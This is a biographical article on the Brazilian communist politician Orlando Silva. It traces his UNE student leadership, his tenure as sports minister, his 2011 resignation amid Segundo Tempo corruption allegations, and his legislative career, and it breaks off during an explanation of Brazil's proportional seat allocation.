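# Orlando Silva: student leader, sports minister and federal deputy in Brazil

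## From the student movement in Salvador to the Communist Party leadership

Orlando Silva de Jesus Júnior (born 27 May 1971 in Salvador, the capital of the state of Bahia) is a Brazilian politician of the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB). He led the National Union of Students (UNE), which represents the country's university students, from 1995 to 1997, and later the Union of Socialist Youth (UJS), a youth organisation close to his party. He joined the federal sports ministry in 2003, became minister in 2006 and resigned in October 2011 over corruption allegations. He entered São Paulo's city council in 2013 and has sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, since 2015. He was elected to the Chamber in 2014 and 2018, but took his council seat and his third Chamber term as an alternate, an unelected candidate who takes a seat when someone elected on the same list leaves it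 or goes on leave. He was not among the deputies elected in October 2026.

### The PCdoB and the Workers' Party

The PCdoB dates its founding to 1922, when militants formed Brazil's first communist party. It became a separate organisation in 1962, when a group broke with the Moscow-aligned leadership and looked first to China and later to Albania as a model. It worked underground during the military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985, and still had to hold its 1983 congress in secret.

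The PCdoB's alliance with the Workers' Party (PT), the larger left-wing party of the former union leader Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, began in 1989, when it joined the coalition behind his presidential campaign. It supported him again in 1994, 1998 and 2002, when he won. Young communists treated the 1989 campaign as their own. In an interview in Müller and Maia's *Especial Fora Collor*, Lindbergh Farias, who joined the PCdoB in 1988 as a medical student in Paraíba and much later became a PT senator, recalled taking a rolled-up red flag to lectures and going straight from class to meet other students in the city centre. He said activists also handed out leaflets about Albania in the university canteen, which he found ridiculous in hindsight.

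Student politics gave the PCdoB, a small party, militants and leaders it could not easily recruit elsewhere. In *Entre movimentos e partidos*, a study of Black students in UNE, Richer (2025) describes how parties put organisational resources into student elections, which in turn train new militants and party officials. He cites earlier research showing that Brazil's left and centre-left parties recruit part of their leadership this way. It is hard to say what share of the PCdoB's leaders came through the universities, but at least two of its national presidents did. Renato Rabelo came out of the student movement in Bahia, and Luciana Santos had been a member of UNE's board. Farias won a seat in the Chamber at 24, two years after becoming president of UNE.

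### How UNE chooses its president

Students founded UNE in 1937. Its headquarters burned in the first hours of the 1964 coup, and the new regime stripped the organisation of its legal standing later that year. Students rebuilt it in 1979 at a congress in Salvador.

UNE is the top level of a hierarchy of student organisations. Each degree course has its own student body, each university has a central one, and most states have a union. A national congress, which now meets every two years, makes the main decisions. Students choose UNE's president indirectly. They elect delegates at their universities, and the delegates vote at the congress for competing slates, each with a programme. The slates receive seats on the board in proportion to their votes, and the winning slate's candidate becomes president. At the 2013 congress, the winning slate took 2,607 votes, or 69% of the 3,764 accredited delegates,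 according to *Veja as resoluções do 53o Congresso da UNE* (2013) by Democracia Socialista, an organised faction of the PT with its own student wing. The new president, Vic Barros, belonged to the UJS.

This system favours whichever group can organise in hundreds of universities at once, which since 1991 has been the UJS. Militants founded the UJS in 1984 in São Paulo's state legislature. It leads what students call the majority camp, a coalition that supplies most of UNE's officers. Richer notes that the UJS has named most of UNE's presidents.

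The PCdoB had to win that position from its ally, the PT. PT activists had won control of UNE in 1987, when the two parties were fighting each other in the universities, sometimes with fists. At a congress in São José dos Campos in those years, a human cordon separated the PT and PCdoB delegates. Farias told his interviewers that the PCdoB walked out of another congress and refused to recognise the board elected there. Proportional representation eased the conflict by giving the losing slate seats on the board and thus a reason to stay. Cláudio Langone, a UNE president from the PT, governed with a vice-president from the PCdoB.

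The reversal came at the 1991 congress, where, by Farias's account, the PCdoB arrived with about 30% of the votes. Rabelo proposed that delegates sit by state instead of by party, which was meant to appeal to the many students who belonged to neither camp and often left congresses annoyed. PT delegates split over the idea. The PCdoB stopped holding separate meetings, spread its people among the state delegations and won by twenty-odd votes. Farias, who became secretary-general at that congress and president of UNE a year later, is describing his own victory, and he admits that the proposal was a clever manoeuvre as well as a way to reduce partisanship.

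### Silva's rise in the student movement

Silva began in student politics in Salvador. He joined the party in 1988, when he was 16 or 17, according to Cintra's *PCdoB São Paulo decide lançar Orlando Silva à Prefeitura da capital*, a profile that the party published in July 2019. At a ceremony in Congress for UNE's eightieth anniversary on 10 August 2017, however, Silva greeted Farias as "my president of UNE" and the man who had started him in politics, according to the transcript in Congresso Nacional's *8ª Sessão Solene* (2017). Farias did not become president of UNE until 1992, four years after the date that the party gives. Both accounts can be true if Silva meant national politics, though the remark may also have been a courtesy to a colleague in the room.

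In 1992, an important year for that whole generation, UNE and the secondary-school students' union led the street protests against President Fernando Collor, whom Congress removed over corruption. Farias said at the same ceremony that he and Silva had just been remembering the first march, on 11 August. Without social media, the organisers had to go from school to school to recruit marchers. Farias recalled that until then people had been saying UNE was dead.

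When Silva was elected president of UNE in 1995, the union had revived and his party had already held its presidency for four years. The party's political organisation within UNE helped him win. He was the first Black president in UNE's history.

### UNE against the Cardoso government

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had beaten Lula in the 1994 election, took office in January 1995, so Silva served his whole term under a government that his party opposed. In higher education, the main disputes were over who should pay for universities and how the state should evaluate them.

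The best-known measure was the National Course Examination, which students called the *provão*, or "big test". Congress created it by law in November 1995, and the education ministry issued the rules in March 1996. According to Osmar Abreu Santos's *A Avaliação da Educação Brasileira Através do Exame Nacional de Cursos*, students finishing their degrees would sit the exam, but the government wanted to profile the courses, not the individuals. The first round, for students graduating in the second half of 1996, covered administration, law and civil engineering. By that December, when the education minister Paulo Renato Souza gave the interview in Cripa (1996), *Ensino fundamental é a prioridade do MEC*, the test had set off a heated argument among academics and students. Souza said his priority was basic schooling, which did little to reassure people in the universities.

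Left-wing students objected to the *provão*, an exam meant to guarantee quality, because they were suspicious of the policies that came with it. Democracia Socialista's *Transformações em curso na educação superior* links the exam to an unprecedented expansion of private higher education, because the government removed the barriers to opening new courses at the same time. It also accuses Cardoso of attacking free tuition and of moving public money to private institutions through student finance.

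The PCdoB made a broader version of the case while Silva was in office. In an insert for the party newspaper *A Classe Operária* on 1 August 1996, Mendonça (1996) traced Cardoso's university plans to a World Bank report from the previous year and argued that they led towards the privatisation of knowledge. This was the party's position, not a UNE resolution, but the two were close. One activist whom Richer interviewed said that leaders of the student organisations defend the line of their parties.

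In the 2017 speech, twenty years after he left the post, Silva described the 1990s as a time when the role of the state was in question and budget discipline dominated policy, which hurt universities. Cardoso's government was also selling state companies in those years, including the mining company Vale do Rio Doce in May 1997. Silva claimed a clear win on free tuition at public universities, saying that there had been a great debate and "we buried that discussion". He raised the subject because the idea of charging fees had returned under President Michel Temer, "now that the university is painting itself with Black people", as he put it.

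The claim is partly right. Public universities did stay free, but the 1988 constitution guarantees free teaching in public institutions, so it is difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to UNE. On most other points Cardoso got his way. Democracia Socialista, a critic of his government, concedes that resistance in the universities was too weak to stop the measures. Cunha's scholarly review of the years 1995 to 2002, *O ensino superior no octênio FHC*, found that privatisation intensified, broadly as the students had warned, and that the boundary between the public and private sectors shifted.

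### The first Black president, and no longer the only one

Profiles of Silva have long called him the first and only Black president of UNE. Cintra used the phrase in 2019, and it still appeared in 2020. In his 2017 speech, Silva praised the number of women leading UNE, but complained that it had had only one Black president in eighty years and asked for more Black presidents.

When the UJS, Silva's own camp, backed another non-Black candidate for the 2019–2021 term, some of its members, especially in Bahia, also complained on social media that Silva was still the only Black president a UNE congress had ever elected.

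Silva was the first Black president of UNE, but he stopped being the only one in 2021, when Bruna Brelaz, a student from Amazonas, took the post. Congresso em Foco describes her as the first Black woman and the first person from Brazil's north to hold it. Sergio Camargo, then head of the federal foundation for Black culture, attacked her identity, saying that she was *parda* (brown) and not Black. Brazilian official statistics and most of the Black movement count both groups as *negros*, and by that standard Brelaz is Black.

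His election brought limited change to UNE's organisation. The board had no post for anti-racist affairs until 1999, two years after he left, and the first national meeting of Black students under UNE's name took place in 2007. A former UNE director from the PCdoB gave part of the reason in an interview with Richer. She said that in her time the party's majority held that class came before race, and that on university admissions it favoured reserved places on social grounds over racial quotas. The Black movement often challenged the PCdoB for this. Black activists in UNE had considerable freedom to raise the subject of race, largely because the parties did not treat it as central, but they got little money or organisational help.

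### From the UJS to Lula's first government

Ricardo Cappelli succeeded Silva at UNE in 1997. By the party's account, Silva then led the UJS, the organisation behind UNE's majority, from 1998 to 2001. In 1998 a rival group on the student left, Rompendo Amarras ("breaking the moorings"), formed to oppose what it called the bureaucratic and conciliatory ways of the UJS leadership. In 2001 Silva joined the PCdoB's Central Committee, which directs the party between congresses. He was 29 or 30 and had been a party member for more than a decade.

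Lula's victory in October 2002 brought his alliance of opposition parties into government, and the PCdoB received the Ministry of Sports. After eight years of fighting the federal government, the party's student wing now had to defend the new one. Laura Karine Maia dos Santos (2007), in *A União Nacional dos Estudantes e a "Reforma Universitária" do Governo Lula*, describes UNE's 2005 congress in Goiânia, where she had hoped to see students mobilise over the government's university reform. UNE's president, Gustavo Petta of the PCdoB, announced that the congress would instead deal with the *mensalão*, a scandal over payments to deputies for their votes, and with the need to defend Lula. Santos writes as a disappointed activist, but some left-wing groups also thought UNE was too close to the PT government. They set up a rival national student body in 2009 and returned only in 2015.

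Silva went from student politics into government. With the PCdoB in charge of the sports ministry, he moved to Brasília as national secretary for educational sport.

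## The sports ministry under Lula and Rousseff, 2003 to 2011

Until January 2003, a single Brazilian ministry ran both sport and tourism. Lula separated them and gave the new Ministry of Sports to his old ally, the PCdoB. Brazilian presidents' own parties seldom have a majority in Congress, so presidents give ministries to allies to hold a coalition together. The ministry was a modest reward, with a first-year budget of R$371 million (reais). The PCdoB also had a plausible candidate in Agnelo Queiroz, a deputy whose name was attached to a 2001 law that assigns 2% of gross lottery revenue to Olympic and Paralympic sport.

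Silva began under Queiroz as national secretary for educational sport. In November 2003 the ministry's executive secretary resigned and Silva took the post, the second most senior in a Brazilian ministry. Queiroz left in March 2006 to run for the Senate, and on 31 March Lula promoted Silva, then 34, to minister. The choice kept the ministry with the PCdoB and put someone in charge who already knew its daily work. Dilma Rousseff, Lula's successor from the PT, kept him on when she took office in January 2011.

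### Where the money went

On 8 April 2009 Silva presented the ministry's budget to a Senate committee and said that it had grown by R$1 billion since 2003, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Educação, Cultura e Esporte* (2009). José Nery, a senator from the small left-wing party PSOL, pointed out that more than R$1 billion of the 2009 budget of about R$1.38 billion came from amendments. Silva could not direct this money himself, because amendments are sums that individual deputies and senators earmark for projects, often in their home states.

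Because the financial crisis had cut tax revenue, the government had also frozen 86% of the total, leaving the ministry R$194 million to spend. Nery asked how the ministry could carry out its programmes with so little. Silva said he was negotiating with the planning ministry and the president, and expected good news in the first half of the year.

About two-thirds of the ministry's 2010 budget went to building sports facilities, according to Fundação Perseu Abramo's *Esporte*, a chapter of the Lula government's own review of its eight years. Between 2003 and 2010 the ministry committed R$2.9 billion to some 12,500 contracts for sports courts, gyms, pools and similar works, and paid out R$1.16 billion of it. States and municipalities carried out the works, while Caixa, a federal bank, monitored them and released the money. By the end of the period, builders had finished 4,134 projects and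 were working on 1,851. Another 4,550 were still being planned or put out to tender, and 1,978 contracts had fallen through.

Progress was slow on the Youth Squares, public sports grounds of about a city block in poor neighbourhoods. Each cost around R$1.6 million. Silva told senators that he expected 250 to 300 squares by the end of 2010. The government's review lists 192 under contract and two opened.

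He wanted to place the squares according to a justice ministry map of violence, with some in every state, but admitted that he could not apply these criteria to earmarked money. One senator had put R$9.6 million of his R$10 million allowance into six squares in places he chose himself.

### How Segundo Tempo worked

Segundo Tempo, the ministry's after-school sports programme, was closer to Silva's own work. He told the Senate that it took shape at a lunch with Queiroz and Cristovam Buarque, then education minister, where Silva suggested the name. It means "second half", with school as the first half of a child's day and sport as the second. Buarque, by 2009 a senator on the committee, added that his ministry had provided the first money. The programme started on 24 November 2003 and built on two smaller schemes from before Lula's government.

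State governments, municipalities and non-profit organisations could run the programme by signing a *convênio*, an agreement under which the federal government pays a partner to carry out a set plan. The partner then opened centres, typically for about 200 children, with activities three days a week outside school hours, and provided coordinators, monitors and a snack. Prisoners and cooperatives in poor communities made much of the equipment under two other ministry programmes.

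The original plan was to use public schools, but many had no free space, and some states and municipalities could not sign agreements because they were in default on earlier obligations. The ministry therefore allowed centres in squares, universities and private clubs. These obstacles also help explain why non-profit organisations were useful partners, although Silva said in 2009 that the ministry had been shifting towards states and municipalities for three or four years. He argued that public bodies' spending was easier to check because they already had to answer to several oversight institutions.

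Checks on non-profit partners depended heavily on the ministry and on the partners themselves. Each partner that received money also chose one of its own overseers, a local organisation meant to monitor the project. University teams joined the monitoring later, and their visits from 2008 to 2010 covered 292 agreements and 1,968 centres.

At the end, the partner had to account for its spending. Congresso em Foco's *Íntegra das respostas do Ministério do Turismo* describes how this worked at the tourism ministry, which used the same kind of agreement. A partner that could not prove it had delivered part of the plan had 20 days to provide evidence or repay the money. If it did neither, it went on a register of defaulters, and 15 days later the ministry opened a special audit that ended at the Federal Court of Accounts.

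The written rules were strict, but they only worked if officials read the accounts. In an interview republished by Instituto Socioambiental (2011), Gil Castello Branco, head of the budget watchdog Contas Abertas, said that many accounts went unexamined and that the government had long ago lost control of the organisations it funded. He was speaking of all federal transfers to these organisations, about R$3.5 billion a year to some 3,500 recipients, not of the sports ministry in particular.

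Segundo Tempo's budget rose from R$24 million in 2003 to R$208 million in 2010. Over those years the ministry spent R$680 million on 888 agreements covering 3.3 million children in 2,387 municipalities. That is about R$205 per child, in line with the R$200 to R$250 a year that Silva quoted to the senators as proof that the programme was cheap.

The number of children who took part is less certain. The government's review counts the children whom partners agreed to serve, not those who turned up. The annual totals do not quite match either. Slides in Ministério do Esporte's *Política Nacional do Esporte* (2005) already put the number of beneficiaries at one million, and the review gives more than a million for every year from 2005, but Silva gave the Senate a figure of 908,280 in April 2009. Even the lower number is large for a programme less than six years old.

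In October 2011 *Veja* magazine accused Silva of embezzling Segundo Tempo money, which he denied (Tavener, *The Rio Times*). His successor and party colleague, Aldo Rebelo, completed the shift towards public bodies, saying that the ministry would sign no more agreements with non-profit organisations. Vera Masagão, a director of the organisations' national association, called this cowardice and "a false solution" (Manzano, 2011).

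### The athletes' grant and the sports incentive law

The athletes' grant (*Bolsa Atleta*) paid a monthly allowance to competitors who had finished in the top three at their level and had no sponsor. Members of Brazil's Olympic and Paralympic teams also qualified. Amounts ranged from R$750 for national-level athletes to R$2,500 for Olympians, with a smaller sum for students. Silva was executive secretary when Congress passed the law in July 2004, and he expanded the scheme as minister. The ministry awarded 925 grants in 2005 and had 3,313 athletes on the programme by April 2009. Silva said 2009 was the first year in which every eligible applicant received a grant, and that half of the women's national football team depended on the scheme.

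Jefferson Praia, a senator and former judo champion of Amazonas state, objected that Olympic athletes were still begging for sponsors and cited a gymnast who had complained in public. Silva answered that she was entitled to the grant, and that some athletes turned down the grant or a state bank's sponsorship hoping for a better offer that never came. Sponsored athletes were excluded from the grant because he did not want to add public money to the income of those who were already well known.

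The sports incentive law was more directly his achievement. The ministry had discussed the idea since 2003, but the bill reached Congress in April 2006, weeks after he became minister, and Lula signed it that December. It lets companies direct up to 1% of the income tax they owe, and individuals up to 6%, to approved sports projects. Professional sport does not qualify. The minister appoints three of the six members of the commission that approves projects. Artists and producers, who already benefited from a similar law, had objected to the new competition for sponsors. Silva credited Congress with settling that argument and passing the bill in record time.

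By October 2010 sponsors had put R$277 million into projects, just over a quarter of the amount the commission had authorised. Silva had hoped that 2009 alone would bring in more than 2007 and 2008 together, but it brought in R$111 million, compared with R$133 million for the two earlier years. The economy, however, was in recession for part of that time.

The money also went mainly to high-performance projects, which received 73.5%, while educational projects received 14.6%. This is a weakness of the design, since companies choose which projects to support and tend to prefer those that bring publicity. The result was awkward for a minister who put social inclusion first in his presentation.

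Silva criticized the Brazilian Olympic Committee even though he needed its cooperation as minister. He told the Senate that guaranteed lottery money had created a "comfort zone" among sports officials. He proposed giving each sport a minimum amount of funding and making anything above it depend on results, but in 2009 he was still negotiating this with the committee.

### The 2007 Pan American Games

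Rio de Janeiro won the right to host the 2007 Pan American Games in August 2002, before Lula was elected. The organising committee ran the event, and the city, the state and the federal government shared the building work. Silva chaired a committee of twelve ministers that coordinated the federal part. Two days before the opening, Lula told newspapers that Silva was involved in the Games "body and soul" (Presidência da República, *Entrevista do Presidente da República*, 2007).

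The Games opened on 13 July 2007 and brought 5,663 athletes from 42 countries to Rio. Early estimates put the cost at around R$400 million, but the government's review puts final spending by public bodies and the organising committee at R$3.57 billion. According to the review, the federal government paid 52.3% of this, which would be almost R$1.9 billion, but the same text elsewhere gives about R$1 billion.

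The Federal Court of Accounts criticised the planning and questioned prices in several contracts. The three governments and the organising committee signed the document dividing up their responsibilities only on 14 January 2007, six months before the opening, which supports the criticism of the planning. Silva had been minister for nine months by then and bears some of the blame, but the original estimate and most of the delay came before he took office.

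In the government's defence, the review cites a study that the ministry commissioned from the research institute Fipe. The study estimated that the spending led private companies to invest another R$6.7 billion and created the equivalent of 178,000 jobs for a year. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what people would otherwise have done with the money, and the ministry had an interest in a high figure.

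When Buarque asked about the Pan venues in 2009, Silva admitted that their use was uneven. The Maracanã complex was busy, but a dispute between the football club Botafogo, which leased the new Olympic stadium, and the athletics confederation had kept athletes off the stadium's track. According to the review, every Pan venue would be used for the 2016 Olympics, but Rio later dismantled the velodrome and built another.

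### Winning the World Cup and the Olympics

FIFA, world football's governing body, awarded the 2014 World Cup to Brazil in October 2007. Brazil was the only candidate left, so the bid was mainly a negotiation over terms. In June 2007, Silva's ministry had coordinated eleven guarantees that the federal government gave FIFA, on matters from visas and security to tax exemptions. The minister responsible for each subject signed the guarantee. FIFA had the final say over the host cities.

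Rio competed against Madrid, Tokyo and Chicago for the 2016 Olympics. The bid committee wrote the plans with 42 federal institutions, and Lula campaigned for Rio abroad. Because he would no longer be president in 2016, he stressed in Presidência da República's *Entrevista do Presidente da República* (2009) that the promises came from the Brazilian state, Rio state and the city. Silva argued to the Senate that South America had never held the Games, and that they would change Rio far more than the three other cities, which were already "ready". The International Olympic Committee chose Rio on 2 October 2009. Silva helped to prepare and promote the bid, but he was not mainly responsible for the victory.

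He had more influence over the preparations for the World Cup, but his stated policy on paying for the stadiums was not followed. In April 2009 he said that he and Lula believed private investors should pay for them, so that states and cities would not have to maintain them. The government would concentrate on transport and public services. But nine of the twelve stadiums belonged to state governments or the Federal District, and the federal development bank opened a special credit line for stadiums.

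In January 2010 Silva signed an agreement with the governors and mayors of the host cities that set out who would pay for what. By July the planned infrastructure, including stadiums, came to R$23.8 billion. Federal loans covered R$10.6 billion, local funds R$7.3 billion and the federal budget R$5.9 billion.

### The dispute over the World Cup law

Four of the eleven guarantees required new legislation. The government sent Congress a bill on the two tax guarantees in April 2010. The other two covered protection of FIFA's commercial rights and compensation for certain losses. Silva's ministry coordinated the drafting of a bill on these, which Rousseff sent to Congress in September 2011.

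By then the argument had moved to whether FIFA could set its own ticket prices and let its sponsor sell beer in the stadiums. Brazilian law gave people over 60 half-price tickets, and many states gave students the same discount, which UNE had long defended. The ministry itself had helped to rewrite the law on football supporters in 2010 to reduce violence, and many lawyers read the new text as a ban on alcohol at matches.

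Silva was in a difficult position because his government had promised FIFA its cooperation in 2007, but he came from the movement that had fought for the student discount. He left office before Congress voted on the law, which Rousseff signed in June 2012. It allowed beer in the stadiums and limited the student discount to the cheapest category of tickets.

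## The spending allegations and the resignation of October 2011

Silva faced two sets of allegations about public money while he was minister. The first, in late 2007 and early 2008, concerned his use of a government payment card, and the sums were small enough for him to repay himself. The second, in October 2011, concerned millions of reais from Segundo Tempo, the ministry's after-school sports programme, and he resigned within two weeks.

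### The payment cards affair

The federal government gives some officials payment cards for expenses that do not fit its normal purchasing procedures. Around the end of 2007 the press began reporting irregular spending on these cards. Reporters found restaurant bills on Silva's card from days when the schedule on the ministry's website showed no official engagements. His best-remembered purchase was a tapioca, a pancake made from cassava starch, which cost R$8.30 according to Curto News' *What is the government corporate card and when can it be used?*

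The ministry replied that it had trouble keeping the online schedule up to date. If so, a blank day did not prove that Silva was off duty. He said his own staff had found the error long before the press did, and he asked for an audit. In early February 2008 he also returned R$30,870.38, everything he had spent on the card, including expenses that complied with the rules. He said the repayment was only a political gesture, made out of outrage at the allegations.

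Congress set up a joint inquiry of deputies and senators into the cards. Marisa Serrano of the PSDB, Cardoso's party, which was by then in opposition, chaired it, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 18ª Reunião de 2008* (2008). José Nery, who would question Silva about his frozen budget a year later, was also a member. The committee approved a proposal by two deputies to summon Silva and another to summon Matilde Ribeiro, the former minister for racial equality, according to a Senado Federal list of its requests.

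The committee's final report, approved over the opposition's criticism, recommended no indictments. This did not amount to an acquittal, since a congressional inquiry cannot try anyone, but Silva stayed in office for another three years.

### Ferreira's allegations

Segundo Tempo was under scrutiny months before the 2011 scandal. That February, the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* reported that the ministry's educational sport secretariat, which Silva had once run, favoured non-profit organisations linked to the PCdoB. It also alleged that the secretariat gave money to phantom organisations and did not check how they spent it. The ministry rejected the report and called the headline sensationalist. Gianna Lepre Perin, the programme's director, defended its work in *Entrevista da diretora do Programa Segundo Tempo* (2011).

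On the weekend of 15 and 16 October, *Veja* published an accusation against the minister himself by João Dias Ferreira, an officer in the military police, Brazil's regular uniformed police force. Ferreira belonged to the PCdoB and had headed a martial arts foundation that received Segundo Tempo money, according to Play the Game's *Allegations of corruption forced Brazil's sports minister to step down* (2011).

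Ferreira was himself under investigation. Police had arrested him in April 2010 on suspicion of fraud involving a project he had run for a time, Knobloch reported in the German weekly *Jungle World*. He knew first-hand how the programme's agreements worked, but he also had a possible motive for shifting the blame. MercoPress (2011) wrote that he had been in jail since the previous year, which must be wrong, because he met opposition politicians that week.

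The alleged scheme depended on the ministry's agreements with non-profit organisations. According to the allegations, some of these organisations paid kickbacks in return for Segundo Tempo funds, and money meant for children's sport went to the PCdoB, partly for its election campaigns. Ferreira said Silva led the scheme.

Reuters (2011) put the alleged kickbacks at up to R$40 million (about US$23 million at the time), and MercoPress gave a similar dollar figure for the previous eight years. R$40 million would be just under 6% of what the ministry spent on Segundo Tempo agreements from 2003 to 2010.

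Ferreira claimed that Silva had personally received bundles of cash in the ministry's garage, according to *Brazil court investigates sports minister Orlando Silva* (2011), a summary of a BBC report. Ferreira also claimed that in March 2008 Silva had proposed an arrangement to keep irregularities in the programme from the oversight bodies and the press.

Silva denied that the March 2008 meeting took place. He said he had met Ferreira only once, when he was still executive secretary under Agnelo Queiroz and the ministry signed an agreement with Ferreira's organisation.

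Much of the public case against Silva rested on Ferreira's word. On 18 October Ferreira spoke privately to opposition politicians. Antonio Carlos Magalhães Neto, who led the conservative Democrats in the Chamber, said afterwards that they had received "material evidence of wrongdoing by the minister and the ministry", but did not say what it was. The Associated Press reported that several people came forward over twelve days to accuse Silva of involvement in kickback schemes. Their claims made the accusation harder to dismiss as one man's grudge, but did not supply the documents that Silva said were missing.

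### Silva's defence

Silva was in Guadalajara, Mexico, for the Pan American Games when the article appeared. He flew back at once and on Sunday evening met Gleisi Hoffmann, Rousseff's chief of staff, at her home in Brasília. *Minister of Sports is accused of corruption* (Giraldi, Macedo and Aquino, 2011) reports that he also asked the justice ministry and the Federal Police to investigate the allegations. The Democrats had already called for his resignation. On Monday he rejected the charges and called *Veja*'s sources "bandits".

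On 18 October he testified for more than three hours before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies. He denied taking programme money in exchange for releasing funds to non-profit organisations. He conceded that the charges were serious, but said it was also serious for a magazine to publish them without proof. *Minister of Sports denies charges of corruption* (Macedo and Lourenço, 2011) reports that he had made his bank statements and telephone records available to the authorities. He defended Segundo Tempo, and said that the Federal Court of Accounts was examining all the suspect agreements.

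Silva also called his accuser, Ferreira, dishonourable and a criminal, and pointed to his arrest. Ferreira's record was a fair reason to treat his claims with caution, but a participant in a fraud could still be telling the truth about who else was involved. The opposition dismissed the hearing as "pure grandstanding" because Silva had spoken before Ferreira, and said it would ask the Chamber to hear Ferreira too.

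Silva then went to the Senate, where he promised to debunk the "farcical" allegations. He said they were meant to force him out of the ministry, Tavener reported. Federal police were interviewing Ferreira at the same time.

The PCdoB also rejected the allegations, which by then concerned its own finances as much as Silva's conduct. Exman and Costa (2011) reported in the business newspaper *Valor* that the organisations at the centre of the alleged scheme were linked to the party.

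### From Rousseff's support to the resignation

Rousseff did not dismiss Silva at first, but she quickly reduced his role. On 19 October, Domingos, Rosa and Monteiro (2011) reported in *O Estado de S. Paulo* that he would no longer speak for the government in the World Cup negotiations or handle the World Cup bill in Congress. Rousseff and Hoffmann would make the decisions on both themselves. Silva lost the most urgent part of his job during the dispute with FIFA over ticket prices and beer.

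On Friday 21 October, Rousseff still said she wanted Silva to stay. She changed her position after the Supreme Court acted, according to Stabroek News' *Brazilian sports minister quits over scandal*.

On 25 October Justice Cármen Lúcia announced that the Supreme Court would open an inquiry into Silva at the request of the chief federal prosecutor, Roberto Gurgel. The case went to that court because it has jurisdiction over serving ministers. Such an inquiry gathers evidence before prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, so opening one does not imply guilt.

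Cármen Lúcia also ordered the transfer of a related case against Queiroz from the Superior Court of Justice, which handles criminal cases against governors. Queiroz had since joined the PT and become governor of the Federal District. Lima (2011), who covered the resignation for the state news agency, reported in *Following resignation of Orlando Silva, government will appoint an acting minister* that Gurgel saw an "intense relation" between the two cases. Lima judged that the inquiry had made Silva's position unsustainable.

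That night, Rousseff's aide Gilberto Carvalho discussed a successor with Silva and the PCdoB's president, Renato Rabelo, but they could not agree on one. Silva resigned the next day, 26 October, after an hour-long meeting with Rousseff. "I decided to leave the government so that I can defend my honor," he told reporters. He said he was innocent and would prove it, and that his five years as minister could not be thrown into a garbage can.

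In a statement that de Sainte Croix quoted in *The Rio Times*, Silva said nobody had presented "one piece of concrete evidence" against him in twelve days. He said he was leaving because the allegations had created a political crisis and he had a commitment to the government.

### How the PCdoB kept the ministry

The ministry's executive secretary, Waldemar Manoel Silva de Souza, was to run it until Rousseff chose a successor. The PCdoB customarily chose the minister, but Exman and Costa report that Rousseff told the party to propose a name or she would pick one herself. She had in mind someone like Flávio Dino, a former judge and deputy from the PCdoB who headed the federal tourism agency.

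The party preferred Aldo Rebelo, a deputy for São Paulo, to Dino. Dino planned to run for governor of Maranhão, while Rebelo had no such plans, and the PCdoB did not want to weaken itself in the coming elections. Rebelo got on well with the opposition and knew football politics from chairing a congressional inquiry into the Brazilian football confederation's contract with Nike. Rousseff also thought he had enough authority within the PCdoB to change how the ministry worked, and she particularly wanted him to cut back its agreements with non-profit organisations, which had proved vulnerable to fraud.

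Rousseff signed the appointment on 27 October, and Imprensa Nacional (2011), the government printer, published it in the official gazette the next day. Rebelo took office on 31 October. He told reporters that change did not mean condemning anyone, which was also a warning to officials who were likely to lose their jobs.

Rebelo's appointment changed less on the World Cup law. Like Silva, he was a former president of UNE, and he immediately defended the student discount on tickets.

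### The other ministers who left in 2011

Silva was the sixth minister to leave Rousseff's government since June, and the fifth over corruption allegations. AFP's *The Minister of Sports, Orlando Silva, is accused of corruption* (2011) lists the earlier four as Antonio Palocci (chief of staff), Alfredo Nascimento (transport), Wagner Rossi (agriculture) and Pedro Novais (tourism). Carlos Lupi, the labour minister, became the seventh to leave, on 4 December. Less than a month earlier, he had said that only a bullet would remove him from office, according to an *O Estado de S. Paulo* report carried by Congresso em Foco.

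The departures did not hurt Rousseff with voters. Her approval rating stood at 71% in a September poll, apparently because people saw her as tough on corruption. Many of the allegations dated from Lula's government, and most of the alleged wrongdoing in Silva's case did too. It was therefore politically safer for her to let a minister go than to defend him, especially if she had inherited him. This helps explain why Silva fell so quickly, but it is not evidence for or against the charges.

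### The inquiries after the resignation

Before Silva resigned, the Public Ethics Commission, which advises the president on the conduct of senior officials, announced that it would examine the *Veja* report. The commission's president, the former Supreme Court justice Sepúlveda Pertence, said the charges might still be "a little green", but that an accusation of bribery was always serious, "depending on who makes it", according to Agência Brasil's *President of Public Ethics Commission says charges against minister of Sports are* (2011). The commission can reprimand officials or recommend their dismissal, but it cannot convict them of a crime. It is unclear what the commission decided about Silva, or what the Federal Court of Accounts concluded about the agreements he said it was examining.

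A 2012 audit by the Brazilian government found weaknesses in the controls kept by the educational sport secretariat, which had carried out and monitored the Segundo Tempo programme. The government had already abolished the secretariat by then. The finding supports the complaint that the ministry supervised its partners poorly, but it does not establish that anyone paid kickbacks or that Silva took money.

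Silva had not been charged when he resigned. Resigning ended his right as a minister to have the Supreme Court handle his case, so the case could pass to another court. It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether prosecutors ever brought charges.

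## Elections and work as a legislator since 2012

Silva, who had been appointed to the cabinet, resigned in 2011. He ran in five elections from 2012 to 2022 and won only two outright. He still spent nearly all the years from 2013 to 2026 in a legislature, because Brazilian elections also select alternates, who can fill vacant seats.

### How votes become seats

Brazil elects its Chamber of Deputies, state assemblies and city councils by open-list proportional representation. Voters choose one candidate or a party, and either vote counts first for the whole list.

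Officials divide the valid votes by the number of seats to get the electoral quotient, which is roughly the number of votes needed to win a seat. TRE-AP's *Retotalização*, a recalculation by the electoral court of the small northern state of Amapá, reports 423,017 valid votes for eight seats in 2022, or about 52,900 votes per seat. The quotient was far higher in São Paulo. According to TRE-SP's *Resultado de votação* (2022), the São Paulo court's list of winners, Guilherme Boulos of PSOL came first with 1,001,472 votes, or 4.22% of the total. That implies some 23.7 million votes for 70 seats, and a quotient of around 340,000.

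A list receives one seat for each full quotient of votes it wins. Its candidates with the most personal votes take those seats, as long as each has at least 10% of the quotient. The list is called "open" because voters, rather than the party, decide the order of its candidates.

Some seats are always left over, and DIAP's *Raio-X das candidaturas no Congresso Nacional* (2026), a guide from a research body that serves Brazil's unions, sets out the current rules for filling them. Lists that reached the quotient compete first, followed by lists that won at least 80% of the quotient and have candidates who won at least 20% of it. If seats still remain, every list can compete, and each seat goes to the list with the highest average number of votes per seat.

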